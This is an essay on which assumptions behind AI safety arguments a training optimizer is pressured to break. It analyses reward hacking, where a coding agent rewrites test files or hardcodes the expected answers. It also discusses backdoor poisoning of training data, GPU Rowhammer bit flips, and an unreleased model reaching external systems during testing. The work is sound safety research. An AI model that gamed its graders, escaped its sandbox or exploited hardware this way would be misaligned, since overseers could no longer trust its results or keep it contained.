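# Assumptions a capable optimizer is pressured to violate, and assumptions about the natural world

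## Background: what an alignment method assumes

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system do what its developers and users want without causing harm. Developers may train the system on people's ratings of its answers, test it before release, have a second system watch its actions, or confine it to a computer with no outside connection. Each of these methods relies on assumptions, which are statements that must be true for the method's safety argument to hold. Training on ratings assumes that the raters can tell good work from bad, and confinement assumes that the computer has no outside connection.

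Assumptions can fail in different ways. A lock may fail because it has rusted or because a burglar has forced it. The average life of locks is a fair guide to when one will rust through, but a poor guide to when one will be forced, because a burglar looks for the lock most likely to give way and works on it until it does. AI training is like the burglar in that it searches many possible behaviours for those that score well, and if breaking an assumption raises the score, the search may end up breaking it. An assumption is *adversarially loaded* when breaking it would raise the score in this way. This definition is rough and needs sharpening before it can settle hard cases.

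### A coding agent and its training

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands until it has finished a task. It is built on a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. Researchers call the trained system a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that turns situations into actions. For the coding agent, the situation is the task description plus everything the agent has read so far, and the action is its next edit or command.

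Developers commonly improve such an agent by reinforcement learning. They score its attempts and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, without showing it the right solution. Whatever assigns the score is the *grader*. It may be a human rater or another model, but in this case it is a set of automated tests, which are small programs that run the agent's code and check the results.

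In one round of training, the agent might be asked to make a program accept dates written in a new format. It makes 64 attempts, and each attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then shifts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actions in the passing attempts become more probable and the others less probable. It repeats this over thousands of tasks. If θ stands for the parameters and R for the score, the algorithm adjusts θ to increase J(θ) = E[R], the average score that the policy would earn across the training tasks.

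The algorithm's only information about the quality of an attempt is R. Suppose eight of the 64 attempts pass. Six repair the program, one returns the expected answers only for the three dates in the tests, and one rewrites the test file so that every check succeeds. All eight earn a 1, so the update makes them all more likely. The last two are cases of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what its designers wanted. A policy can reward hack without understanding what it is doing or intending to cheat.

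The worry is much older than the technique. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In the story, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener also worried about machines that can learn, because they would not be obliged to make the decisions their owners would have made.

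### Seven premises of a safety claim

The claim that the coding agent is safe needs an argument, and engineers in some safety-critical industries have long had to write such arguments down as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety cases were later proposed for advanced AI.

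For the coding agent the argument runs roughly as follows. In training, the agent earned high scores for code that passed tests. Before release, it behaved well on a set of trial tasks. Therefore it will write the software its users ask for, and do no damage in the process. The conclusion follows only with the help of further premises, among them these seven:

1. The policy will not exploit the grader. It will not rewrite the tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.
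2. The training tasks resemble real use. Practice tasks tend to come with a clear description and a finished set of tests, while a customer's request may be vague and concern a live database.
3. The chips compute correctly. Training involves an enormous number of multiplications, and a defective processor can return a wrong result without any error message.
4. The training environment has no route to outside systems. The agent practises on an isolated machine, and a forgotten network setting or a stored password could connect that machine to others.
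5. Outsiders have not tampered with the data. Much training material comes from the public internet, where anyone can plant examples that teach a model to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase.
6. Good behaviour under test predicts good behaviour in use.
7. The reward code has no bug. A test runner that crashes before it has checked anything, for instance, should not report a pass.

Some of these assumptions are similar. The seventh concerns whether the scoring program works as intended, and the first concerns what the policy does with any gaps that remain. Even a scoring program without bugs can have gaps, since no set of tests checks everything. The second concerns tasks and the sixth concerns conduct, so an agent could meet the same kinds of task before and after release and still act differently if it had some sign that it was being watched.

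If one premise is false, the agent may still be harmless, but the argument no longer gives any reason to think so. If seven independent premises are each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. This calculation treats each 95% as a fixed property of the world, like the failure rate of a light bulb, but training could change some of these probabilities.

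Developers have recently had trouble with two of the seven assumptions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a period of limited internal use in which a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. This violated the sixth assumption. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It reasoned that a useful evaluation has to match real use in both the mix of situations and how long each one lasts, and it found that improvement on the new evaluations carried over to safer behaviour in production.

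The fourth assumption failed in the summer of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. For two weeks, OpenAI held back reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. A hacking test is a harsher setting than ordinary coding practice because the task is close to breaking into systems. Still, developers have to establish that a training machine is isolated, and they can be wrong about it.

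### From Wiener's devils to optimization

Wiener also distinguished the rust from the burglar, in theological terms. In "Progress and Entropy", a chapter in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he describes the scientist as playing a game against disorganization and asks whether the opponent is a Manichaean or an Augustinian devil. The Manichaeans thought of evil as a power in its own right, with malice and plans, while Augustine thought of it as incompleteness, a lack of order.

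Wiener's two devils call for different tactics. The Manichaean devil wants to win and will use any trick. He hides his policy and changes it when his opponent begins to work it out. Wiener compares him to a poker player who bluffs. Uncovering the Augustinian devil may take all of a scientist's resources, but he then stays uncovered because he does not change his behaviour to confuse anyone. Wiener cites Einstein's aphorism that God is subtle but not mean. He concludes that a physicist's work depends on his best moments, because no opponent exploits his bad days, whereas a chess player's results depend on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will exploit his mistakes.

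In the book's last chapter, Wiener explicitly rejects preparing for the cleverer devil at all times, because guarding against a deceitful nature wastes effort on tricks that nobody is going to play. The physicist's trust in nature is therefore a professional adaptation, and a scientist with a detective's outlook would get little done. The argument also applies to AI safety, where time and attention are limited too. A team that treats every premise as the target of a cunning opponent will have less of both left for the premises that really are targets.

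Wiener discusses a case that fits neither of his two devils, though he does not add a third for it. A disease that medicine seems to have conquered may return because the germ has mutated, and its new traits can at least appear deliberate. A few pages after introducing the devils, Wiener explains that natural selection can produce this appearance without any intent, because it removes the ill-adapted and what remains looks purposeful. The germ does not scheme like the Manichaean devil, but it can change after we understand it, which the Augustinian devil should not do. Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty because it is also a process of variation and selection with no evident malice.

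Computer security researchers took the opponent seriously. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham discuss cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines prove their identity to one another. They explain that these protocols often fail, even though they may consist of only two to five messages, because an enemy may control the network. Writing a protocol is therefore like programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They contrast this with the familiar task of programming Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by accident.

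One of their cases is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, and each machine held the key so that it could check the PIN by itself. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number next to it. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card, type in his own PIN and take out the other person's money. The design assumed that the PIN and the account number on a card belong to the same customer, and nobody had examined that assumption. Wear and tear would hardly ever break it in a way that gave someone access to another account, because a scratched strip is far more likely to be unreadable than to carry another valid account number.

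Careful experts also missed flaws of this kind for years. In a protocol that Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published in the early 1980s, Alice sends Bob a secret key that she has signed and then encrypted for him. The signed part does not mention Bob, so he can decrypt the message, encrypt the signed part again for a third person, and impersonate Alice until her timestamp expires. The flaw went unnoticed until Martín Abadi found it in 1994. A weakness in a 1978 protocol that Needham co-wrote lasted seventeen years. Anderson and Needham concluded from such cases that designers must be explicit about their starting assumptions and goals. They also report surveys of fraud in banking and electricity metering, where most attackers left the encryption alone and exploited blunders in design or management. One prepayment meter protected the amount of credit on a token but not the tariff, so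 a token with a tiny tariff could keep the meter running almost indefinitely. Attackers exploited whichever assumption was easiest to break, which was not the one the designers had worked to protect.

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, spread the contrast between the two computers. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), Schneier used it to separate reliable software, which must survive random faults, from secure software, which must survive someone who keeps trying to make it fail. Steven Bellovin, then at AT&T Labs, put the point in terms of probability. On a slide in *Security and Software Engineering* (2001), Bellovin wrote "Your adversary is creating improbabilities" and added that race conditions will happen. These are bugs that appear only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order. In ordinary use that might happen once in several years, and a programmer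 could reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who can trigger both operations repeats them until they collide, so the rate from ordinary use no longer applies.

Accidental bugs can also create weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. In another of Bellovin's cases, a program for encrypted remote login generated its keys at random but did not set the eight parity bits as the encryption library required. Each bit had an even chance of being right, so all eight were right once in 256 times. The rest of the time, the library rejected the key and silently used one consisting of zeros, which anybody could guess.

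Schneier (2008) wrote in *The Security Mindset* that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail. One of Schneier's examples is a company that sells ant farms by post and will send a tube of live ants to any address a buyer writes on the card. In another, a student collecting her car from a dealership found that she only had to give her surname. Most customers would be pleased at the convenience, but someone with the security mindset would wonder who else could collect the car.

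Readers of the essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security professionals study failures that somebody has engineered. He conceded that natural or freak events are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse, so the engineer's advice may be better to follow in practice. He gave no figures, but if he is right, showing that an opponent could exploit a weakness is not enough to show that it is the greatest danger.

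In all of these texts, the trouble comes from an enemy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shifted the focus from the enemy to the search itself. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral asks Amber to imagine a system that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the system misbehave, and that a billion inputs arrive every second. If the inputs are chosen without regard to the flaw, the expected wait for a bad one is about 10^2,291 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Someone who understands the system may find a bad input in an afternoon. These invented numbers show how large the gap between chance and search can be, not how large it usually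 is.

When Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer must outwit an intelligent enemy, Coral replies, "What matters isn’t so much the ‘adversary’ part as the optimization part." The difficulty comes from a force that systematically selects for particular outcomes, because such a force can reach states that the designers never imagined. An *optimizer* here is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score higher, so a thief, a training algorithm and Wiener's germ all qualify.

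The dialogue then distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper level of skill, which means doubting one's own reasoning. An ordinary paranoid encrypts a password file and hides the key somewhere else, and may go on to hide seven keys in seven places. Coral objects that these safeguards do not fail independently, because an intruder who has found a way to read the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk, and with it the other five. She would instead store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check against but cannot turn back into the original. The system then no longer depends on the file staying secret, which in Coral's words removes an assumption "that might be put under a lot of pressure".

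Coral also suggests, with little confidence, a method for finding such assumptions. One writes down the story behind one's belief that the system is safe, then removes every word that refers to what one wants. The dialogue replaces "Nobody can guess the password", which only predicts that the attacker fails, with two claims. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Together they put the attacker's chance against any one password at about one in a thousand. The second claim breaks down into a one-second delay between attempts, an attack that lasts less than a month, and fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. These figures allow just under 800 billion tries, and one can check each of them.

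The first assumption about the coding agent, "The policy will not exploit the grader", looks weak when treated this way because it is a prediction of success, and "exploit" only names the outcome we hope to avoid. A factual version would have to list which files the agent can write to, what the test runner reads, and which incorrect programs would pass. Yudkowsky's own example of a statement that still needs refinement is about training. It is the belief that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, will reach only networks of a certain kind, and that no network of that kind would work out how to kill its programmers. The search that worries him is the training process itself, with no outsider involved.

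The dialogue gives illustrations but no measurements, and it does not define the pressure it warns about. Whether an assumption is under pressure must depend on which search is meant and what raises its score. A coding agent is exposed to several searches at once: the training algorithm's optimization, its own search for a passing solution, outsiders' attempts to control it, and the team's comparison of several versions to ship the one with the best results.

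## What makes an assumption adversarially loaded

An assumption is adversarially loaded for a particular optimizer when it meets three conditions:

- *Reach*: the optimizer's choices can affect whether the assumption holds.
- *Gain*: violating the assumption raises the score by which the optimizer selects.
- *Search*: the optimizer tries enough options to find a violation.

The assumption that the coding agent will not exploit its grader meets all three conditions. The training algorithm has reach because the agent can edit the test file and the algorithm selects among attempts that include such edits. There is gain if the average reward is higher when the assumption is violated than when it holds, or E[R | violated] > E[R | holds], averaged over the options the optimizer actually tries. In the round of 64 attempts, the two that cheated both scored 1, while the other 62 averaged about 0.10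 because only six of them passed. For optimizers that keep only the best option they find, the comparison is between the best violating option and the best of the rest.

How much an agent gains by cheating depends on the task and on the agent's skill. If 60 of the 62 genuine attempts passed, they would average 0.97, and cheating would add almost nothing. On a task that no genuine attempt can solve, cheating adds the full point, so the pressure on this assumption is greatest on the tasks the agent finds hardest.

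A search with enough attempts will probably turn up even rare violations. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 rewrites the tests. A round of 64 attempts at one task will almost always contain none of these, but over 5,000 tasks the agent makes 320,000 attempts, and about 32 of them will rewrite the tests and pass.

An assumption is *neutral* for an optimizer that cannot influence whether it holds, or whose score stays the same when it fails. "No asteroid will hit the data centre" is neutral for lack of reach, because training cannot steer an asteroid. "The agent's comments describe its code accurately" is neutral for lack of gain if the tests don't check the comments. A neutral assumption can still be false. Comments may become less accurate during training as a side effect of other changes, since the score does not reward accuracy. An assumption that meets the conditions of reach and gain but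 not search may stop being neutral in a longer training run.

An assumption is *protected* when violating it lowers the score. For example, an edit that stops the program from starting fails every test, so training makes the agent more likely to leave the program able to run.

Reach and gain correspond to two arrows in a causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses to work out what a decision-maker has an incentive to influence. The diagram contains a decision D, a utility U and other variables, with an arrow for each causal influence. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system chooses posts (D), the posts shape the reader's opinion (O), and posts and opinion together determine the number of clicks (U). The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on O if it can change its expected clicks by way of O. The test keeps the posts that an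 optimal system would show, but gives the reader the opinion that some other posts, d, would have produced. The incentive exists if this changes the expected clicks, so that E[U with O as under d] ≠ E[U]. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path D → O → U. The arrow from D to O is reach, and the arrow from O to U is gain.

The definition needs both arrows, one from the agent's action to the variable and one from the variable to the agent's objective. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that an earlier definition required only that the agent would do better if it could manipulate the variable at will, so it included events the agent cannot feasibly achieve. For example, a recommender would collect more clicks if the day had thirty hours, but it cannot lengthen the day by choosing which posts to show.

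A path in the diagram does not by itself show that an agent is pressured to violate an assumption. The coding agent controls whether the program starts, and that affects the score, so there is a path, but the agent gains by keeping the assumption true. The theory also describes optimal policies, which by definition miss nothing that would raise the score. Real training stops after a finite number of tries and can miss such opportunities, so the search condition is needed too.

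### The same assumption under different optimizers

An assumption can have a different status in each of the searches that act on the coding agent.

| Assumption | Training algorithm | Outside attacker | Team choosing a version to ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy will not exploit the grader | Loaded | Mostly neutral, since passed tests bring an attacker little | Loaded, if the team compares versions on the same tests |
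| The chips compute correctly | Mostly protected, since errors tend to lower scores | Loaded, if the attacker can run programs on the same chip | Mostly protected |
| Outsiders have not tampered with the data | Neutral, since the algorithm does not write the data | Loaded | Neutral, if the planted behaviour leaves test results unchanged |

Whether an assumption about a component is adversarially loaded also depends on the component's job. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main AI system is more likely to exploit a supervising model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the main system's goal, such as a tool that inspects its internal workings. A model with the same weaknesses could therefore be risky as a grader but fairly dependable as an inspector.

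The likelihood of an exploit also depends on capability, meaning the resources that the main system can spend on developing one. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a paraphrase of Schneier that distinguishes security that stops your little brother from reading your files from security that stops major governments. Even for the same files on the same disk, "nobody else can read these files" may be safe to assume against your little brother and reckless to assume against a major government.

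None of the three conditions requires a motive, and neither does Yudkowsky's idea of an optimizer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) likewise defines intention without reference to what goes on inside the agent. Under this definition, an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so.

Their paper also has the closest existing terms for the contrast between loaded and neutral assumptions. They call part of the world *manipulable* if deliberate action on it can easily cause harm, and *stable* if side effects are unlikely to. Their example is a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet. Testing the box by fumbling with it would show only that it is stable. They compare this to software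 that makes a user type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a project, which prevents accidents but does nothing against an intruder. A secret password would help with both.

### How a true-or-false statement can come under pressure

Pressure cannot make a true assumption false. As *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* points out, anyone whose security assumptions are all true, including the assumption that these assumptions are sufficient, is safe. The paper attributes the pressure to the fact that AI developers run systems whose first task is to learn what is true and what is false. If one of the developers' assumptions is false, a system that is better at working things out is more likely to act on the flaw. For example, developers might delete some dangerous material from the training data and assume that the model will never learn it, but a sufficiently capable model might infer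 the missing material from the data around it.

Some assumptions are claims about future behaviour, such as "the policy will not exploit the grader". Optimization affects whether such an assumption holds, because training determines which policy will exist. Training on a different score or for longer could produce a policy that does exploit the grader.

Other assumptions state fixed facts, such as "no incorrect program passes these tests". Once the tests are written, the statement is already true or false, and training can only reveal which. *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, gives an example, though for a different purpose. The number 82,000 consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in every base from 2 to 5. Nobody knows whether any number above 1 has this property in every base from 2 to 6. A rough probability argument suggests that none does, and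 a check of numbers up to 2,000 digits has found none. Garrabrant says he would rather stake the world on there being no such number than accept a 1% chance of the world being destroyed. He then argues that AI alignment differs from such a bet, and from averting an asteroid or a plague, because optimization amplifies small errors. The plague may not belong on that list, since germs evolve. One reader objected that the example undercuts his argument, because the number either exists or does not, and building a superintelligence would not change that.

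The reader is right about the number, and Garrabrant's warning still applies to most of what alignment methods assume. The two points fit together in a short formula. Suppose that the agent can exploit its grader only if the tests have a gap. Then

P(exploit) = P(gap) × P(training finds and reinforces it | gap).

More search doesn't change the probability that the tests have a gap, but it raises the probability that an existing gap is found. If the developers are 95% sure that the tests have no gap, and a short training run would find an existing gap one time in a hundred, the risk is 0.05%. If a long run would almost certainly find it, the risk is close to 5%. The developers' confidence in the tests was reasonable in both cases, but with the short run, being wrong would rarely have had consequences.

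Read literally, the definition makes "no incorrect program passes these tests" a neutral assumption, since no training run can change whether it is true. That label alone would be misleading, because the safety argument also assumes that the agent will not submit such a program, and this second assumption is loaded whenever the first might be false. When an argument relies on both, the assumption about behaviour is the one to classify, and the risk is at most the probability that the first assumption is false.

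Some false assumptions do harm even when no optimizer is searching for ways to exploit them. For example, a bridge may fall because its design used the wrong figure for the strength of its steel. Neutral assumptions fail in this way, and ordinary engineering methods, such as testing samples of the steel, are suited to them.

### Hardware: bit flips and an evolved circuit

For most purposes, "the chips compute correctly" is an assumption about nature. Rowhammer is the best-known exception. A computer's working memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row over and over at high speed can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Ordinary programs seldom read memory this way, but an attacker can do it on purpose to change data that belongs to someone else, and may gain control of the machine.

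Researchers first found the effect in the memory of ordinary processors and recently showed it in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most AI systems. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight bit flips in four banks of memory on one NVIDIA model, the A6000, and none on two others. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used better access patterns and found an average of 14,311 flips per bank on the A6000, and between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte across four models. The A6000 had not changed between the two studies, and the more skilful search exposed more of a weakness it already had.

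The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each block of data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. This works well against random faults because two rarely hit the same block. Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Of the double flips, 306 were on the A5000, the most vulnerable model.

The defence fails because attackers can cause so many single flips that some blocks receive two by chance. The four banks tested on the A5000 hold about 17 million blocks of 16 bytes and had about 94,000 flips between them. By a rough calculation, if the flips had landed at random, about 265 blocks would have received two, which is not far from 306. The expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of single flips, so making single flips a hundred times as common makes double flips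 about ten thousand times as common. As with Bellovin's race conditions, the assumption that two flips rarely coincide was sound only at the natural rate. With error correction switched on, the A6000 still had an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which forced a reset, and the researchers showed that an unprivileged user could gain control of the system.

Reach varies with the equipment and the attacker's skill. In *FlippyRAM*, a large-scale study of how common the problem is, fully automated attacks caused flips in 12.5% of the datasets, a lower share than laboratory work had suggested. In half of the datasets without flips, the attack had failed earlier, while working out the memory layout. The assumption that a machine's memory is sound may therefore be effectively neutral for a hobbyist but loaded for a specialist who has studied the machine. A coding agent that is allowed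 to run its own GPU programs during training has the kind of access that Lin and colleagues assume for their attacker. Random tinkering would almost never flip a bit that raised the agent's score, but an agent that can read the published research could start from that instead.

The second hardware case involves no attacker. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes an experiment on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells can be set to act as different logic gates. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none, and each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

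He started from 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the real chip, and scored it by how far its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Each new generation kept the best configuration and bred 49 others from parents chosen by rank, with random mutations. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts for both tones. By about generation 4,100 the output was perfect.

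Digital designers assume that cells behave as logic gates and affect one another only through the wires that connect them. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without harming the circuit's performance. This left 32 cells that he could not fix. Some had no connected path to the circuit's output. One had an output that went nowhere, yet fixing that output badly degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

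All three conditions hold here. The settings determined how the cells interacted, better discrimination raised the score, and 5,000 generations of 50 circuits gave 250,000 trials. The search could not make the chip disobey physics, but it could easily find a circuit that did not work as digital logic. The digital model describes only circuits whose designers avoid certain arrangements of gates, and Thompson's procedure allowed those arrangements. Thompson was pleased with the result because he wanted evolution to use everything the silicon could do, but it would have been a problem for an engineer who had certified the circuit from a logic simulation.

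The experiment also shows that counting trials is a crude way to measure search. There are about 10^542 possible settings of 1,800 bits, so 250,000 trials covered a tiny fraction of them. Evolution succeeded because the score rewarded small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, failed. A score that gives partial credit can lead a search to a violation that random sampling would never find.

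Because of small quirks in the measuring equipment, Thompson's scoring formula gave a small positive score to circuits that just passed the input through to the output, and in early tests the population got stuck on this useless solution. He adjusted two constants in the formula so that such circuits scored zero.

Temperature illustrates the other two classes. The chip was at about 31°C during evolution, give or take five degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker. The assumption "the circuit works at this temperature" was protected inside the range because circuits that failed there lost points. Outside the range the assumption was neutral, so whether the circuit worked there was left to chance.

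### Data that outsiders can write

Developers often treat flaws in training data as accidental noise, such as garbled pages, duplicates and mistakes, so they expect a few bad documents to have little effect among billions of good ones. Earlier research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants data, made a related assumption, that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents to poison a larger model, because larger models are usually trained on more data.

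Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A larger dataset may even help an attacker by offering more places to plant the same 250 documents.

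Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and current frontier models may be much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. But when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

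An attacker's reach also depends on whether the planted text survives the filtering that developers apply to web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that earlier work mostly looked at well-known sources such as Wikipedia and ignored this filtering. They developed a way to estimate how much malicious content gets through, and concluded that attackers could poison training data at web scale through public discussion interfaces, where outsiders can add text to other people's pages.

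Dataset owners who wish no one harm but want to protect their copyright have a reason, as saboteurs do, to violate the assumption that outsiders have not tampered with a model's training data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) altered training text so that a model would learn a secret response that appeared nowhere in the data, to let a dataset's owners prove that somebody had trained a model on it. This required altering less than 0.005% of the tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) and did not lower the models' benchmark scores.

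Ordinary testing offers little protection against planted data because a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger. A team that compares versions on standard tests therefore has no reason to prefer the clean one. Random corruption bad enough to matter would probably show up in those tests, but planted data may not, because an attacker can choose changes that don't affect the results.

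### A reward with the wrong sign

An accident at OpenAI suggests that not every assumption about the reward is adversarially loaded, even though the reward seems to be the most exposed part of training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes using human ratings to train a language model to continue stories in a positive tone. While reorganising the code, someone accidentally introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

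The training objective was meant to be r − βK, where r is a reward based on human ratings, K measures drift from the original model's English, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. A bug reversed the sign of the whole expression. That alone would have given −r + βK, which rewards drift as well as low ratings and would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was in effect trained on −r − βK. It learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Because the instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run that is going wrong, as workers on Toyota's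 assembly lines can.

"The reward has the right sign" was a neutral assumption for the training algorithm, which adjusted the model's parameters and could not edit the code that computed the reward. The algorithm did not make the bug more likely, and it would have optimized a correctly signed reward just as strongly. Once the bug was there, though, optimization greatly increased the damage. Without training on the faulty reward, the model would have gone on writing ordinary stories. A neutral assumption can therefore be among the most important to check, even though selection does not affect the chance that it fails.

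The answer is different if the optimizer is the team. Researchers investigate disappointing results, so they were certain to find this bug once somebody read the output. They would be less suspicious of a bug that made the results look better than they were, and might well keep the code that contained it. The assumption "the reward code has no bug" is therefore adversarially loaded for bugs that make results look better, while the team's scrutiny protects it against bugs that make them look worse. The policy is also an optimizer, since it can find inputs that the code handles wrongly. So whether a reward bug counts as adversarial depends on which bug it is and how it came to exist or to matter.

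### What a very strong optimizer could not reach

As optimizers improve, they can violate more assumptions. The sequence of attacks on GPU memory took little more than a year, and a system that understood chips better than any engineer might find weaknesses that nobody has thought of. If whether an assumption is adversarially loaded depends on the optimizer's capability, every assumption may seem loaded for a strong enough optimizer, which would make the distinction useless.

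No optimizer can make a false mathematical statement true, change a law of physics, or alter the past, though it may alter records of the past. Each guess at a truly random 50-bit password has the same chance of success whether a child or a superintelligence makes it. But an attacker may find a way to make more guesses, read the password from the machine's memory, or learn that the random number generator was not random. The mathematics still holds, so the optimizer is pressured to violate the premises that connect it to a physical machine. In Thompson's circuit, similarly, the algebra of logic gates was correct, but the cells were not behaving as logic gates.

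Being able to violate an assumption also does not mean an optimizer gains by doing so. A powerful optimizer might be able to corrupt a company's payroll records, but if that never raises its score, the search will not tend to select for it. Farquhar and colleagues build on this idea by proposing to train an agent only on those effects of its actions that do not pass through parts of the world it should leave alone, such as a user's political opinions. The agent can still influence those opinions but no longer has an incentive to. The researchers acknowledge that it may do so as a side effect, so the method relies on those parts of the world being stable, and they describe proving stability as an open challenge.

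*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, under the heading of niceness as the first line of defence, quotes similar advice to avoid building powerful adversarial optimizers at all rather than count on containing them. Following this advice leaves fewer assumptions that a strong system would gain by violating, but it makes the safety argument depend heavily on one claim about the system's aims. Training helps determine those aims, so if the grader sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour, that claim is adversarially loaded too.

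## How selection raises the chance that an assumption fails

Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* argues that optimization amplifies small errors, starting with a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives the chance that a randomly picked number exceeds 4 as about 0.006%, but that is the chance of landing more than four standard deviations from the mean in either direction. The chance of exceeding 4 is about 0.003%, though the correction doesn't affect the argument. A list of a million such numbers will contain about 32 that exceed 4, so picking the largest is practically certain to give one of them.

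Selection makes a rare property common only when the property is associated with a high score. The list also contains about 32 numbers below −4, but the largest number is never one of these. About 100,000 numbers have a 7 in their sixth decimal place, and the largest has a 7 there one time in ten, the same as a random pick. These three properties behave like violations of a loaded, a protected and a neutral assumption, respectively.

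Garrabrant's second example uses random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. One person picks the number furthest from 0.499 and another the number furthest from 0.501. In a list of ten, each person is about as likely to pick a number near 0 as one near 1. In a very long list, the first person almost certainly picks a number close to 1 and the second a number close to 0. If any number on the list exceeds 0.998, the first person picks from the top end, because nothing at the bottom is as far from 0.499. Otherwise the two ends are equally likely. For a list of n numbers, the chance that the first person picks a number above 0.499 is therefore 1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ, which is 51% for ten numbers and 93% for a thousand. The 0.002 difference between the targets would be very hard to notice in a small trial, but it largely determines the result of a large search.

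Garrabrant contrasts AI alignment with averting an asteroid by the precision each requires. He roughly describes a scientist as good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and a mathematician as good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The scientist's skill is enough for the asteroid because nothing searches through asteroids for the one that will hit the Earth. For AI systems, Garrabrant hopes for the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets, and he considers certainty that a system is safe an impossible standard.

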